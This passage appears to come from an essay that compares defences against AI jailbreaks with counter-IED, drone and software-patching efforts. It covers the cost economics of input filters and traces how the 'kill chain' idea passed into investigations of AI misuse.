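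In one cost calculation, a $2.85 million launcher firing $30,000 rockets at $50,000 drones breaks even after roughly 144 interceptions, if every rocket hits. A filter also has a high initial cost and a low cost per use, but checking one more request costs far less than firing one more rocket. AI companies can therefore avoid much of the expense that defenders against IEDs faced.

| | Roadside bombs | Drones | Software flaws | Jailbreaks |
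|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker reuse an attack? | No | Only if the drone survives | Yes, until a patch | Yes, until a patch |
| Does one update protect everyone? | No | Sometimes, for software | Only those who install it | Yes, on the company's own service |
| Is there a complete fix? | No | No | For some classes of flaw | None known |
| Who suffers the harm? | People on the road | Anyone the drone can reach | Mostly the software's users | Often someone other than the user |

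Software flaws are the best match for how jailbreaks spread and how companies fix them. But the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan provide a long record of how many attacks the defenders stopped and how many got through, which software security often lacks.

### Has anyone made this comparison before?

No published work seems to compare route clearance with jailbreak filters directly. The closest is TaoSecurity's *Comparing IEDs and Digital Threats* (2012), a blog post about an interview with Lieutenant General Michael Barbero, then head of JIEDDO. It lists similarities between IEDs and hacking, including cheap attacks that impose huge costs on defenders and opponents who change their methods within weeks. It also repeats his advice to pressure the networks behind the devices. The post predates modern language models and doesn't discuss where the comparison fails.

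TaoSecurity also states that the desire to move "left of boom" inspired Hutchins and colleagues' paper. That paper divides a hacking operation into seven stages, called a kill chain, and argues that defenders can stop the operation by blocking any one stage. It briefly mentions earlier work on the stages of an IED attack, from funding to explosion, but takes the term "kill chain" from military targeting. Counter-IED work plausibly influenced the paper, but probably less than the blog post suggests.

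The kill chain later reached people who investigate AI misuse. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) expanded it to ten stages and applied it to propaganda, scams and other online abuse. By October 2025 Ben Nimmo was a principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). These investigators inherited the idea of finding an operation's weak points and disrupting it early, which is part of attacking the network and draws little from route clearance.
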